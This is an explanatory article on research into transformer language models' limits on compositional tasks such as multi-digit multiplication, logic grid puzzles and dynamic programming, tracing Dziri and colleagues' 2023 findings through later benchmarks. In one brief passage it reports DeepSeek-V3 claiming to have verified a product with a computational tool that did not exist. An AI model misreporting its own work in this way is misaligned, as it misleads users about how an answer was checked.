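# Limits of Transformer Language Models on Compositional Reasoning: The Findings of Dziri and Colleagues and What Followed

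## What compositional tasks are and how their difficulty is measured

A compositional task is a problem solved by carrying out several simple operations and combining their results into one exact answer. In long multiplication, for example, anyone who knows the one-digit products and how to carry can work out 7 × 49 without having memorized it, and can multiply numbers they have never seen before. By early 2023, large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could write essays and computer code, but they often got multiplication wrong once the numbers had three or four digits.

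In *Faith and Fate* (NeurIPS 2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues set out to explain that mismatch and learn whether the errors were incidental or pointed to a deeper limitation. Nouha Dziri later said, in Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (2025), that the models did amazingly well on certain tasks and were "shockingly stupid" on others. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4 and the others her team tested, but later researchers still use the team's way of measuring difficulty.

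Dziri and colleagues' main hypothesis is that models get answers right by matching pieces of a computation to ones in their training data and reproducing the results, without having a general procedure that works on any input. They call this linearized subgraph matching. A subgraph is part of a computation's diagram, and "linearized" means written out as a line of text. This matching would give quick, correct answers to problems that resemble the training data but fail on rare or complicated ones.

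Dziri and colleagues also explain failure with a hypothesis they call error propagation. In a long computation, later steps use the results of earlier ones, so an early mistake makes later results wrong, and the chance of a correct final answer should fall quickly as the number of steps grows.

Either hypothesis could be true without the other. A model that had fully learned the school method of multiplication but made occasional mistakes would also do worse on longer numbers, even without matching. Falling accuracy on bigger problems is therefore not enough to tell the hypotheses apart. Doing so requires a measure of how much computation a problem takes and a way to see which steps went wrong.

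### How language models learn and write answers

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a fixed stack of layers. A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or short runs of digits. The network uses the tokens so far to calculate the probability of each possible next token. The program then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Models that generate text this way are called autoregressive.

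Generating an answer one token at a time is awkward for arithmetic. Once the model has written a token, it stays in the text, even if a later step shows it to be wrong. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) also points out that the network has the same number of layers available before every token, so it cannot spend longer on a hard answer than on an easy one. A model that answers 7 × 49 straight away also has to begin with the leftmost digits, which the school method produces last.

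A model acquires its abilities in pre-training, during which it predicts the next token in a huge amount of text while an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers, or parameters, to reduce its errors. The parameters then stay fixed unless someone trains the model further. Further training on solved examples of a particular task is called fine-tuning, and it usually takes thousands of examples or more. Without fine-tuning, users rely on the prompt, the text they give the model to continue, which doesn't change the parameters. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) distinguished two kinds of prompt in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction but no solved examples, while a few-shot prompt contains some, typically ten to a hundred in their work.

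A model that fails zero-shot may have had little training on the task, or the prompt may have been unclear. These explanations are much less plausible if the model still fails after fine-tuning on a million or more solved examples.

Nye and colleagues proposed working around the fixed stack of layers by letting the model write down its intermediate results in what they called a scratchpad. Their training example for 29 + 57 first records that 9 + 7 gives 6 with a carry of 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8 with no carry, and finally states the answer, 86. Each step is small enough for one pass through the network, and later steps can use the earlier written results.

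Chain of thought, now the more common term, covers any intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A scratchpad is a chain of thought with a fixed format. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the two by how the text serves as memory: a scratchpad is designed to store values for later steps to reuse, whereas in an ordinary chain of thought the values merely appear in sequence. The models of early 2023 wrote out long workings mainly when a prompt or training examples showed them how. Developers have since trained "reasoning models", beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, to do so without a demonstration.

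The addition experiment also shows how generalization is tested. Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models on sums of numbers with one to eight digits. They then tested the models in-distribution, on new sums of the kinds and sizes seen in training, and out-of-distribution, on sums of nine- and ten-digit numbers. On the longer sums, models without a scratchpad failed completely, while models with one improved with size. Solving problems longer than any in training is called length generalization. The test is demanding but fair, because a person who understands how to add eight-digit numbers can add nine-digit numbers without further teaching.

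### Drawing a computation as a graph

Dziri and colleagues used computation graphs to describe problems as different as multiplication and logic puzzles in a common form. A computation graph is a diagram of one run of an algorithm.

When an algorithm A runs on an input x, its graph has a set of nodes V and a set of directed edges E. Each value that arises during the run has a node v, and s(v) denotes that value. Each node other than an input also has an operation, op(v), from a short list of allowed basic operations. Edges run into v from the nodes that supply the operation's arguments, so if the operation is f and those nodes are u_1 to u_j, then s(v) = f(u_1, …, u_j). The inputs are source nodes, which have no incoming edges. Exactly one node has no outgoing edges, and its value is the output, A(x). The graph has no loops, because no value can depend on itself.

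For multiplication, the basic operations are multiplying one-digit numbers, adding, taking the last digit, taking the carry and joining digits. The graph of 7 × 49 has the source nodes 7, 4 and 9. Arrows from 7 and 9 lead to their product, 63, and arrows from 63 lead to its last digit, 3, and its carry, 6. Arrows from 7 and 4 lead to 28. Arrows from 28 and the carried 6 lead to their sum, 34, and joining 34 to the 3 gives 343.

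This problem contains a smaller one. Gallagher (2024), in *Faith and Fate*, a commentary that shares the paper's title, points out that the nodes 7, 4 and 28, with the arrows between them, are the whole graph of 7 × 4. The matching hypothesis is about pieces like this. A model that has seen "7 times 4 is 28" many times can reproduce it from memory, but that alone is not enough to work out the carry and the sum.

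Through error propagation, one early mistake can make the final answer wrong even if every later step is correct. Suppose a model multiplying 49 by 7 recalls 7 × 9 as 56 instead of 63. It writes 6 and carries 5, correctly adds 28 and 5 to get 33, and answers 336 instead of 343.

To train a language model on the steps, one must first flatten the graph into a sequence of text. The model can use only earlier text, so every value must come after the values it depends on. Mathematicians call this a topological ordering, and a graph often has several. For 7 × 49, 28 can come before or after 63, but 34 must come after both 28 and the carried 6.

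A scratchpad, as Dziri and colleagues use the term, is one such ordering written out in words. Their sample for 35 × 90 has six numbered steps and a final sum. A multiplication example took about 250 tokens with a scratchpad and about 20 with only the question and answer. They tried several wordings, from terse to verbose, and kept the one that worked best. They acknowledged that other ways of turning the graph into a sequence might give different results, so a model that fails with one scratchpad might succeed with another.

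### Depth, width and parallelism

With the graph in hand, difficulty becomes something one can count. Dziri and colleagues give each node a layer number, which is the length of the longest path to it from a source node. **Reasoning depth** is the largest layer number in the graph, or in other words the length of the longest chain of steps in which each needs the one before. For **reasoning width** they take the shortest distance from each node back to a source node, and the width is whichever distance occurs most often. **Average parallelism** is the number of nodes divided by the reasoning depth. For 7 × 49, drawn as above, the figures are these:

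| Value | Where it comes from | Layer number (longest path) | Shortest distance from an input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 4, 9 | inputs | 0 | 0 |
| 63 | 7 × 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 28 | 7 × 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | last digit of 63 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | carry from 63 | 2 | 2 |
| 34 | 28 + 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 343 | 34 joined to 3 | 4 | 3 |

The longest chain runs from 7 through 63, 6 and 34 to 343, so the reasoning depth is 4. Dividing the number of nodes, nine, by this depth gives an average parallelism of 2.25.

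Width is less satisfactory. Distances 0 and 2 each occur three times, so there is no single most common distance. More seriously, Dziri and colleagues wanted width to estimate how many values a solver must hold at once, but their definition gives a distance rather than a count. *GroundCocoa* (2024), a benchmark for compositional and conditional reasoning that adopted these measures, describes width as the most common number of nodes in a layer, which is closer to that purpose. The 2023 definition is probably best treated as a rough proxy.

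The depth and size of a computation graph place different demands on a transformer. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) compares a model that writes out its steps with one that reasons internally by running its layers repeatedly. The first works through the graph node by node, so the number of steps grows with the number of nodes. The second can evaluate a whole layer of the graph in parallel, so it needs only as many rounds as the graph is deep. A wide, shallow problem therefore requires a long scratchpad even though little of the work has to happen in sequence.

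These numbers describe an algorithm, and the same problem may be solvable by several algorithms. If the graph of 7 × 49 split 34 into its two digits before joining them to the last digit, it would have eleven nodes and a depth of 5. Someone who notices that 49 is one less than 50 can compute 350 − 7 without carrying. So a large reasoning depth means that the chosen method is long, but a solver may have found a shorter one.

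Later researchers have tried to close that gap. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) studies the task of finding a path through a network from a start to a goal. It measures difficulty by lookahead, the number of rounds of search needed to determine the correct next move. The distance from start to goal can overstate difficulty, because if the network is a single unbranching chain, the next move is obvious however far away the goal is.

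Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *GRADS*, faced a similar problem when generating questions for AI research agents, since adding facts to a question does not make it harder if a solver can bypass them. They counted a step only if its conclusion could not be derived without it, and set the difficulty by the longest chain of such steps. Models at three levels of ability all scored lower on each harder band of questions. This is decent support for depth as a predictor of difficulty, provided the steps are necessary. Dziri and colleagues did not filter steps this way, so their graphs record the steps of a textbook method even if a cleverer solver could skip some.

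### The three tasks

Dziri and colleagues chose tasks with exact answers, adjustable size and steps that a program can check. Researchers can make a problem larger by adding a digit, a house or a list entry without changing the rules. They can also use a program to generate the correct computation graph and compare it node by node with what a model wrote.

The multiplication problems run up to five digits by five digits. The school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which takes two one-digit products for 7 × 49 and twenty-five for a pair of five-digit numbers. There are 90,000 five-digit numbers, so there are 8.1 billion such pairs, too many to teach by listing them, but a few lines of code can solve them all. Gallagher thinks this makes the task suitable, because large models ought to be able to multiply if they could learn anything from enough examples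 or really did reason step by step.

**Einstein's puzzle.** In this logic puzzle, the solver uses clues to fill a K × M table, where K is the number of houses and M is the number of attributes, such as the owner's name, pet or car. *Life International* printed a well-known version on December 17, 1962, with fifteen sentences about five houses and the question of who owns the zebra. The attribution to Einstein is probably apocryphal, according to Quanta Magazine. To generate their puzzles, Dziri and colleagues filled a table at random, wrote down all the true clues of certain types, and then removed redundant ones, keeping enough to leave a single solution.

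In one sample puzzle from Dziri and colleagues, Peter, Eric and Arnold live in a row of three houses, and each has a favourite sport and a car. One clue puts Arnold in the third house. The next deduction combines two clues. The tennis lover and the soccer lover are neighbours, so the basketball lover must live at an end of the row, and Eric loves basketball. Since Arnold has the third house, Eric must have the first and Peter the second. Eric owns the Toyota, which is directly left of the Ford, so the Ford is at the second house and the Tesla at the third. The Ford's owner loves tennis, so Peter loves tennis and Arnold loves soccer.

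In each round, their algorithm finds the empty cell or cells that it can fill with the fewest clues, fills them and repeats the process. This round of elimination is the only basic operation. In the computation graph, the clues are the source nodes, the partly filled tables are the intermediate nodes and the finished table is the output.

That graph probably understates the work, because it includes only successful eliminations and leaves out abandoned attempts and the search for a combination of clues that works. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark of the same kind of puzzle that shares three authors with the 2023 paper, measures difficulty in two other ways. The first is the number of possible tables, which is (N!)^M for N houses and M attributes, or 216 for three houses with three attributes and about 25 billion for five with five. The second is the number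 of times an automatic solver called Z3 hits a contradiction and has to backtrack. Puzzles with no such conflicts can usually be solved by straightforward deduction, while the others require trying assumptions and withdrawing those that fail.

**Choosing non-adjacent numbers.** The remaining task comes from dynamic programming, a technique that solves a problem by solving smaller versions of it and reusing their answers. Given a list of whole numbers, each from −5 to 5, the solver must choose numbers with the largest possible total without choosing any two that are neighbours in the list. Choosing the largest number first can fail. In the list 4, 5, 4, it gives a total of 5, while choosing the two 4s gives 8.

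The algorithm starts at the right-hand end. Let a_i be the number at position i, and dp_i the best total available from position i onwards. The solver can skip a_i and keep dp_{i+1}, or take it, which rules out its neighbour, and get a_i + dp_{i+2}. Choosing nothing at all is worth 0. Hence

dp_i = max(dp_{i+1}, a_i + dp_{i+2}, 0),

where anything past the end of the list counts as 0. For the list [3, 2, 1, 5, 2] this gives:

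- dp_5 = max(0, 2, 0) = 2
- dp_4 = max(2, 5, 0) = 5
- dp_3 = max(5, 1 + 2, 0) = 5
- dp_2 = max(5, 2 + 5, 0) = 7
- dp_1 = max(7, 3 + 5, 0) = 8

The best total is 8. To find the numbers that add up to it, the algorithm goes through the list from left to right and selects a number if dp_i equals a_i + dp_{i+2} and the number to its left has not been selected. It selects the 3 because 8 = 3 + 5. It skips the next number, 2, which satisfies the equation (7 = 2 + 5) but is next to the 3. It then skips the 1, which does not satisfy the equation, selects the 5, and skips the last 2 because it is next to the 5. Dziri and colleagues asked for the answer as a list with 1 for each selected number and 2 for each of the others, which here is 1, 2, 2, 1, 2. When several selections tie for the best total, the correct answer is the list that comes first in dictionary order, so each problem has exactly one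 correct answer.

They wrote the program for this task so that all lists of the same length have a graph of the same shape, whatever numbers they contain. All lists of five numbers therefore have the same reasoning depth, whereas puzzles with the same number of houses can need different numbers of elimination rounds. There are 161,051 possible lists of five numbers, few enough to train a model on nearly all of them, but about 26 billion possible lists of ten.

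## How released models perform on multiplication and logic puzzles

Dziri and colleagues first tested released language models on the three tasks without any further training. Between January and May 2023, they tested OpenAI's GPT-4, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) and GPT-3, Meta's LLaMA, and Google's Flan-T5. Hardly anyone uses these models now, but the argument about compositional tasks began with their scores.

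### The scores of early 2023

Each model answered 500 test problems per task. Dziri and colleagues tested the models both zero-shot and few-shot. The few-shot prompt for choosing non-adjacent numbers gave five solved examples. In another version, each example also included a scratchpad. The few-shot prompt for multiplication explained the school method in words before giving examples such as 22 × 2 = 44.

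Without examples, ChatGPT got 55% of the products of two three-digit numbers right, and GPT-4 got 59%. Even if each figure rests on 500 problems, chance could shift it by about four points either way, so the gap between the two models could be due to chance. The drop in accuracy on larger problems is much too large for that. GPT-4 scored 4% on products of two four-digit numbers, according to Quanta Magazine, and the models' accuracy was close to zero on the largest problems. Going from three digits to four less than doubles the number of one-digit products, from nine to sixteen, but GPT-4's score drops to about a fifteenth of what it was.

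Accuracy on Einstein's puzzle also fell towards zero as the tables gained houses and attributes, and it fell as puzzles needed more rounds of elimination. When the task was to choose non-adjacent numbers, accuracy fell as the lists grew longer, and LLaMA and Flan-T5 scored near zero at every length.

Examples that gave only the answer barely helped with multiplication or the number lists, and they made the puzzle results worse. Scratchpad examples, which gave GPT-4 a full worked solution to imitate, helped more. They improved its accuracy for most problem sizes on all three tasks, but accuracy still fell to zero as the problems grew.

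Dziri and colleagues also plotted accuracy against average parallelism, and accuracy again fell as parallelism rose. This is weaker evidence for an effect of parallelism than it appears, because a longer multiplication has a computation graph that is bigger in nearly every respect. The plot therefore cannot separate the effect of parallelism from that of depth or length.

To find out whether the models simply lacked practice, Dziri and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on up to 1.8 million solved problems.

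### Multiplication without written steps

Interpreting a more recent multiplication score requires knowing what the model could do before it answered. Some tests make the model write the product immediately, while others let it write thousands of tokens of working first. In ordinary use, a chatbot may also use a calculator or run code.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found, in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, that four of 13 models got over 90% of four-digit multiplication problems right when they had to answer immediately. GPT-4 got 4% right in early 2023.

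The difference between answering with and without written reasoning is clearer with longer numbers. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 500 multiplication problems. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits and included decimals and negative numbers. Where a model's settings allowed it, they ran the test twice, once with maximum reasoning and once with little or none. An answer counted as exact only if it was correct to 15 significant digits.

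| Model | Exact answers, long reasoning | Average tokens | Exact answers, little or no reasoning | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.8% | 8,749 | 14.2% | 21 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 87.2% | 1,820 | not tested | |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.2% | 5,789 | 18.2% | 22 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 63.6% | 6,921 | 20.2% | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.2% | 11,901 | 20.6% | 101 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 13,698 | 13.6% | 22 |
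| Kimi K2 | not tested | | 23.2% | 78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not tested | | 15.6% | 11 |

These models are from 2025, and newer ones have replaced most of them. With little or no reasoning, none got a quarter of the products right, and GPT-5 scored near the bottom. In the same low-reasoning setting, GPT-5 got 76.6% of additions and subtractions exactly right, so trouble reading long numbers does not explain its errors in multiplication.

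Many of the wrong answers began with correct digits. Kreitner and colleagues also measured roughly what share of the 15 digits a model got right before its first mistake. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning averaged 30.9%, counting exact answers as 100%. Without the exact answers, a typical wrong answer had about three correct leading digits, which is about as accurate as a quick estimate.

Digit count is only a rough guide to difficulty, since zeros make multiplication easier. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, therefore define "arithmetic load" as the total number of digits in the two numbers times the number of nonzero digits. The load of 47 × 36 is 4 × 4 = 16, while 400 × 300 has more digits but a lower load, 6 × 2 = 12. Across models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Alibaba, accuracy fell steadily as the load rose, and it was often near zero above 100, the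 load of two five-digit numbers without zeros. Kreitner and colleagues' result for GPT-5 with long reasoning shows that this limit does not apply to all language models.

Balter and colleagues also gave the models the same problems as text, pictures and speech. The models identified more than 99% of the numbers correctly in every format but still got the products wrong. So the errors arose mostly in the calculation, even when the problem was a picture.

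### Which digits go wrong

*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) found that models' errors in multiplication were more orderly than guessing would produce. The study tested five small models that anyone can download on 16,991 multiplication problems, ranging from one digit by one digit to three digits by four. Each prompt consisted of the two numbers and an equals sign, and the models could write at most ten tokens, which left no room to work through the steps.

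Qwen3.5-2B, a model from Alibaba with about two billion parameters, got 56.4% of the products right. Its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average, which would be an error of about 60 for 99 × 55 = 5,445.

The tens digit was wrong in 3,542 of the model's answers, and in 92.7% of those cases the wrong digit and the right one were both odd or both even. If the right digit was 4, for example, the model tended to write 0, 2, 6 or 8. Four of the nine possible wrong digits match the right one in this way, so picking a wrong digit at random would produce a match 44.4% of the time.

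The pattern was different at the other end of the number, where 64% of the errors in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column were off by exactly one. A missed or extra carry would cause this kind of error. Only the largest products reach these columns, so the percentages are based on fewer errors.

Bolton and colleagues had expected carries to explain more of the errors than they did. Earlier work on addition by Wen and colleagues (2026) had found that errors cluster where the carry coming from the right is close to tipping over to the next whole number, as if a little noise inside the model pushed it across. When Bolton and colleagues fitted that account to two-digit products, it predicted the errors worse than a flat line would have. Multiplication probably blurs the pattern because each column sums several partial products and can pass on a much bigger carry than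 in addition. Accuracy was still lower on products with more carries.

The odd-even effect was much weaker in two other Qwen models, at 69.5% and 67.9%, and absent in Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-E2B. The Llama and Gemma models were the least accurate, with 25.0% and 28.8% of products right, so they may have been guessing too often for any pattern to show. Either way, the effect is not a general trait of transformers.

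The result for Qwen3.5-2B does not fit well with the idea that the model uses the school method and occasionally makes random errors, because random errors would produce odd and even digits about equally often. The model seems to get some properties of the answer right, such as its rough size and whether a digit is odd or even, without getting the digit itself right.

### Multiplication with written reasoning

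Models multiply much better when they can write out their working, and they have improved quickly. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, tested OpenAI's models on multiplying longer and longer numbers. He said in the university's *Q&A with the Experts* (October 2024) that o1 struggled with numbers beyond nine digits. GPT-4o, which was not trained to reason at length, struggled with four-digit numbers.

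About a year later, GPT-5 got 97.8% of Kreitner and colleagues' products exactly right. Letting the model write out its reasoning at length moved it from near the bottom of the table to the top. Their figures do not show where its accuracy begins to fall, because the test mixes short and long numbers.

However, models that write more are not always more accurate. GPT-OSS 120B came second with fewer than 2,000 tokens per problem, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote more than seven times as much and got only 27.8% right. Kreitner and colleagues regard the token counts as a problem even when the answers are correct, because a model that needs thousands of tokens for one multiplication cannot fit many into a long calculation.

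Training a model to reason does not guarantee good arithmetic either. *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test in which models multiplied ten pairs of five-digit numbers, three times each. OpenAI's o1 got all 30 answers right. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, got 28 right, but DeepSeek-R1, the same company's reasoning model, got only four. Ten problems is a small sample, and R1's result was out of line with its scores on other benchmarks, so it may be due to the set-up. Still, the gap between o1 and R1 is a reason not to treat "reasoning models" as a single group.

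*LLM Mental Math*, an informal check by the programmer sanand0 (2025), tests more recent models on seven fixed products, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In the June 2026 update, each model had five tries at each product, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 right. In May 2025, no model had solved the product of the two nine-digit numbers.

The comparison between the two dates is less reliable than it sounds. In the earlier run, the checking program had rounded the correct answer to the nine-digit multiplication, so it could have marked a right answer wrong, and sanand0 did not rerun the older models. The problem is also a poor test of calculation because its two numbers are 987654321 and 123456789. People write about such patterns, so the answer may well appear in the training data.

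A better test of whether a model has a general procedure is to change the problem in a way the procedure can still handle. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) switches from base 10 to base 7, which uses only the digits 0 to 6 and has columns for ones, sevens, forty-nines and so on. The school method works the same way in base 7, with fewer one-digit products to know.

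The test gave open reasoning models 32 attempts at each of 50 problems. Every base-10 addition problem was solved at least once. A larger share of problems went unsolved in base-7 multiplication than in base-10 multiplication or base-7 addition. DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small model, failed on 6% of three-digit base-7 multiplications and 74% of four-digit ones.

This fits the view that familiarity matters a great deal, because the two bases need computation graphs of much the same shape. It does not show that the models were only matching remembered pieces, because a person who knows the method perfectly would also make more mistakes in base 7, having practised the base 10 tables since childhood.

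### Multiplication with a calculator

When a model can use a calculator or a programming language, the length of the numbers hardly matters. Python, for instance, multiplies whole numbers of any ordinary length exactly. As Kreitner and colleagues point out, the model can still make mistakes outside the arithmetic, because it has to recognize which operation the problem needs, set it up correctly and wait for the result.

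Having a chatbot run a program is enough for someone who just wants the product. But a correct answer obtained this way provides little evidence about Dziri and colleagues' hypotheses, because the program carries out the steps in which a model would have to combine intermediate results. A fair comparison with the 2023 scores therefore has to exclude tools, even though they count towards what a chatbot can do for its users.

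### Logic grids after 2023

Logic grid puzzles are harder to solve with a calculator than multiplication problems, and they show the effect of written reasoning even more clearly. The ZebraLogic benchmark of Lin and colleagues contains 1,000 puzzles, 40 for each size from two houses with two attributes to six houses with six. A model gets credit for a puzzle only if every cell of its table is right. Lin and colleagues sorted the puzzles by the number of possible ways to fill in the table. They classed puzzles with fewer than a thousand as small and those with ten billion or more as very large.

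| Model | Small | Medium | Large | Very large | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% | 78.7% |
| o1-mini | 87.5% | 76.8% | 39.0% | 12.0% | 59.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7% | 28.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 36.2% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 31.7% |

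The lower three models were not trained to reason at length. They did well on small puzzles but solved almost none of the large ones, much like GPT-4 two years earlier. Size alone did not solve the problem. Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was one of the largest open models of its time, solved none of the very large puzzles.

The accuracy of the o1 models and DeepSeek-R1 also declined as puzzles grew, but the decline came at larger sizes than for ordinary models. The o1 models wrote roughly ten times as many tokens as the ordinary models, most of them in a hidden chain of thought. Lin and colleagues found that the amount of reasoning grew with the number of contradictions an automatic solver ran into on the same puzzle, but no longer kept up with that number on the hardest puzzles.

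They also gave GPT-4o many attempts at each puzzle. GPT-4o overtook o1-mini when someone who knew the solution picked its best attempt, but the gain was much smaller when the program took the most common answer. So GPT-4o's attempts often included a correct table, but there was no reliable way to identify it without outside help.

These scores, too, went out of date within months. In July 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team reported 95.0% on ZebraLogic for Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, compared with 37.7% for the previous version with its reasoning mode switched off. The newer model has no separate reasoning phase, though it can write out steps as part of its answer. To score 95%, it must have solved at least two-thirds of the very large puzzles, even if all its mistakes were on them. It can therefore handle the sizes at which o1 failed more often than not, and larger puzzles would be needed to find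 a size at which it mostly fails.

### "The Illusion of Thinking" and the replies to it

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a much-discussed paper from June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued that reasoning models break down in the same way as earlier models, but on larger problems. They tested the models on four puzzles of adjustable size and used a simulator to check every move in each solution.

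The best known of the four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. In the river crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of coloured checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

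Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, for example Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "thinking" mode on and off. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both versions failed completely beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was nearly perfect at five disks, but its accuracy had collapsed by ten.

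Two further findings suggested that the failure was due to more than difficulty sustaining long reasoning. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. When Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out, accuracy still collapsed at about the same point.

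Difficulty depended on more than the number of steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete the 31 moves of a five-disk Tower of Hanoi but failed on a river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that longer river crossings are rare on the web, so that the model had seen few of them in training. The Tower of Hanoi also follows a simple repeating rule, whereas a river crossing requires some search.

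Within days, Alex Lawsen published a reply called *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), naming Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author. It objected that the test required models to print every move, which for large towers takes more tokens than they are allowed to write. When asked instead for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models produced a correct one. The reply also pointed out that Shojaee and colleagues had marked models down for not solving river crossings with six or more pairs, which have no solution when the boat holds three people. Lawsen later said that the reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes.

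The point about the river crossing is correct and invalidates the scores for those sizes, but it does not explain the failure at three pairs, which is solvable. The point about output length is only partly right. Even at ten tokens per move, ten disks need about 10,000 tokens, well within Claude 3.7 Sonnet's limit of 64,000. Thirteen disks would exceed that limit at the same rate. The limit can therefore explain failures on the tallest towers but not the collapse between five disks and ten. A correct program shows that a model can state the procedure, but not that it can carry out a thousand moves without an error.

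Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) also found mixed results when they retested models in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They had models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, so that no single answer was very long, but the models still struggled at around eight disks. However, the models succeeded on solvable river-crossing puzzles with more than a hundred pairs.

Later in 2025, Meyerson and colleagues got much further with the Tower of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They supplied the strategy, asked a small model for one move at a time in separate calls, and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks without an error. The researchers' program divided the task and ran the voting, so the success belongs to the whole system. Still, it shows that the model could do the single steps and that the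 failure in the Apple tests was in carrying out a long run of them without mistakes.

### What a test score leaves open

Song, Han and Goodman (2026) note in their survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, that researchers usually judge reasoning by what models write, because the models' inner workings remain largely opaque. The test conditions for released models can also be uncertain. Kreitner and colleagues told every model not to use a calculator, and the visible reasoning and frequent errors suggest that the models did not use one. But outsiders cannot check what happens on OpenAI's or Google's servers, so Kreitner and colleagues treat the scores of those companies' models as upper bounds.

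A model's description of its tools doesn't prove whether it used any. In sanand0's test, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that it had checked a multiplication result with a "reliable computational tool" that did not exist.

A correct answer also does not show how the model reached it. In the same test, OpenAI's o3-mini simplified a product by rewriting 8,901,234 as 9,000,000 − 98,766, which is not the school method that Dziri and colleagues drew as a graph. Balter and colleagues measured how likely two Qwen models were to continue a multiplication problem with the opening words of different methods. Both models favoured splitting one of the numbers into parts over working column by column. This is evidence of how the models tend to begin an explanation, but they may calculate differently when they answer immediately.

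Models with similar scores can also fail in different ways. In Bolton and colleagues' test, the smaller Qwen3.5 model was slightly more accurate than the larger one (60.8% versus 56.4%), but the odd-even pattern in its errors was far weaker.

The most serious gap is that the developers of the leading models do not publish their training data. Testing models on new problems partly helps. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark for algebra and arithmetic, uses a program to generate new products of up to 15 digits from a random seed, and a model is very unlikely to have seen the same problem before at that length. But it will have seen many of the smaller products within the problem, which are what matter for the matching hypothesis.

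Developers may also have trained their models on millions of worked multiplications of the same length as the test problems. A high score on 15-digit numbers would then be an in-distribution result and wouldn't show how the model would handle longer ones. To tell whether a model is generalizing to new lengths, researchers have to know which lengths it was trained on, and the surest way to know is to train it themselves.

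## Training GPT-3 on small problems and testing it on larger ones

Scratchpad examples in prompts raised GPT-4's accuracy on three-digit products from 59% to 92% but did not help with the hardest problems. Dziri and colleagues thought that pre-training might have included too few such problems, so they fine-tuned GPT-3 on nearly all possible small problems and tested it on larger ones.

If the models failed only because they had too little training on multiplication, a model trained on a million small problems should learn the rules and solve larger ones too. Under the matching hypothesis, it should do well only on problems of the sizes it was trained on.

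Newer models have long since replaced GPT-3, and some reasoning models now multiply much longer numbers. This older experiment has the advantage that Dziri and colleagues knew what training they had added.

### The training problems

Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on each task. For multiplication, they generated every pair of numbers with up to four digits each, as long as the product of their digit counts was no more than 9. That includes three digits by three and four by two, but not four by three. There are 1,799,091 such pairs if each combination of lengths counts once, which matches the 1.8 million they report. They set aside a tenth of the problems for validation (checks during training) and another tenth for testing, so the model probably trained on about 1.44 million.

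For the task of choosing non-adjacent numbers, Dziri and colleagues used all 177,155 lists of up to five integers from −5 to 5. Setting aside a fifth of these leaves about 142,000, the count in the main text. There were far too many possible logic puzzles to list, so they trained on a sample of about 41,000, with up to four houses and four attributes. The paper's appendix swaps the 142,000 and 41,000 figures.

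In most runs, "larger" meant more digits, longer lists or bigger tables. In others, Dziri and colleagues divided the problems by the reasoning depth or width of their computation graphs. This adds little for the number lists, because their depth depends only on their length. The puzzles give a more independent check, since puzzles of the same size can differ in depth.

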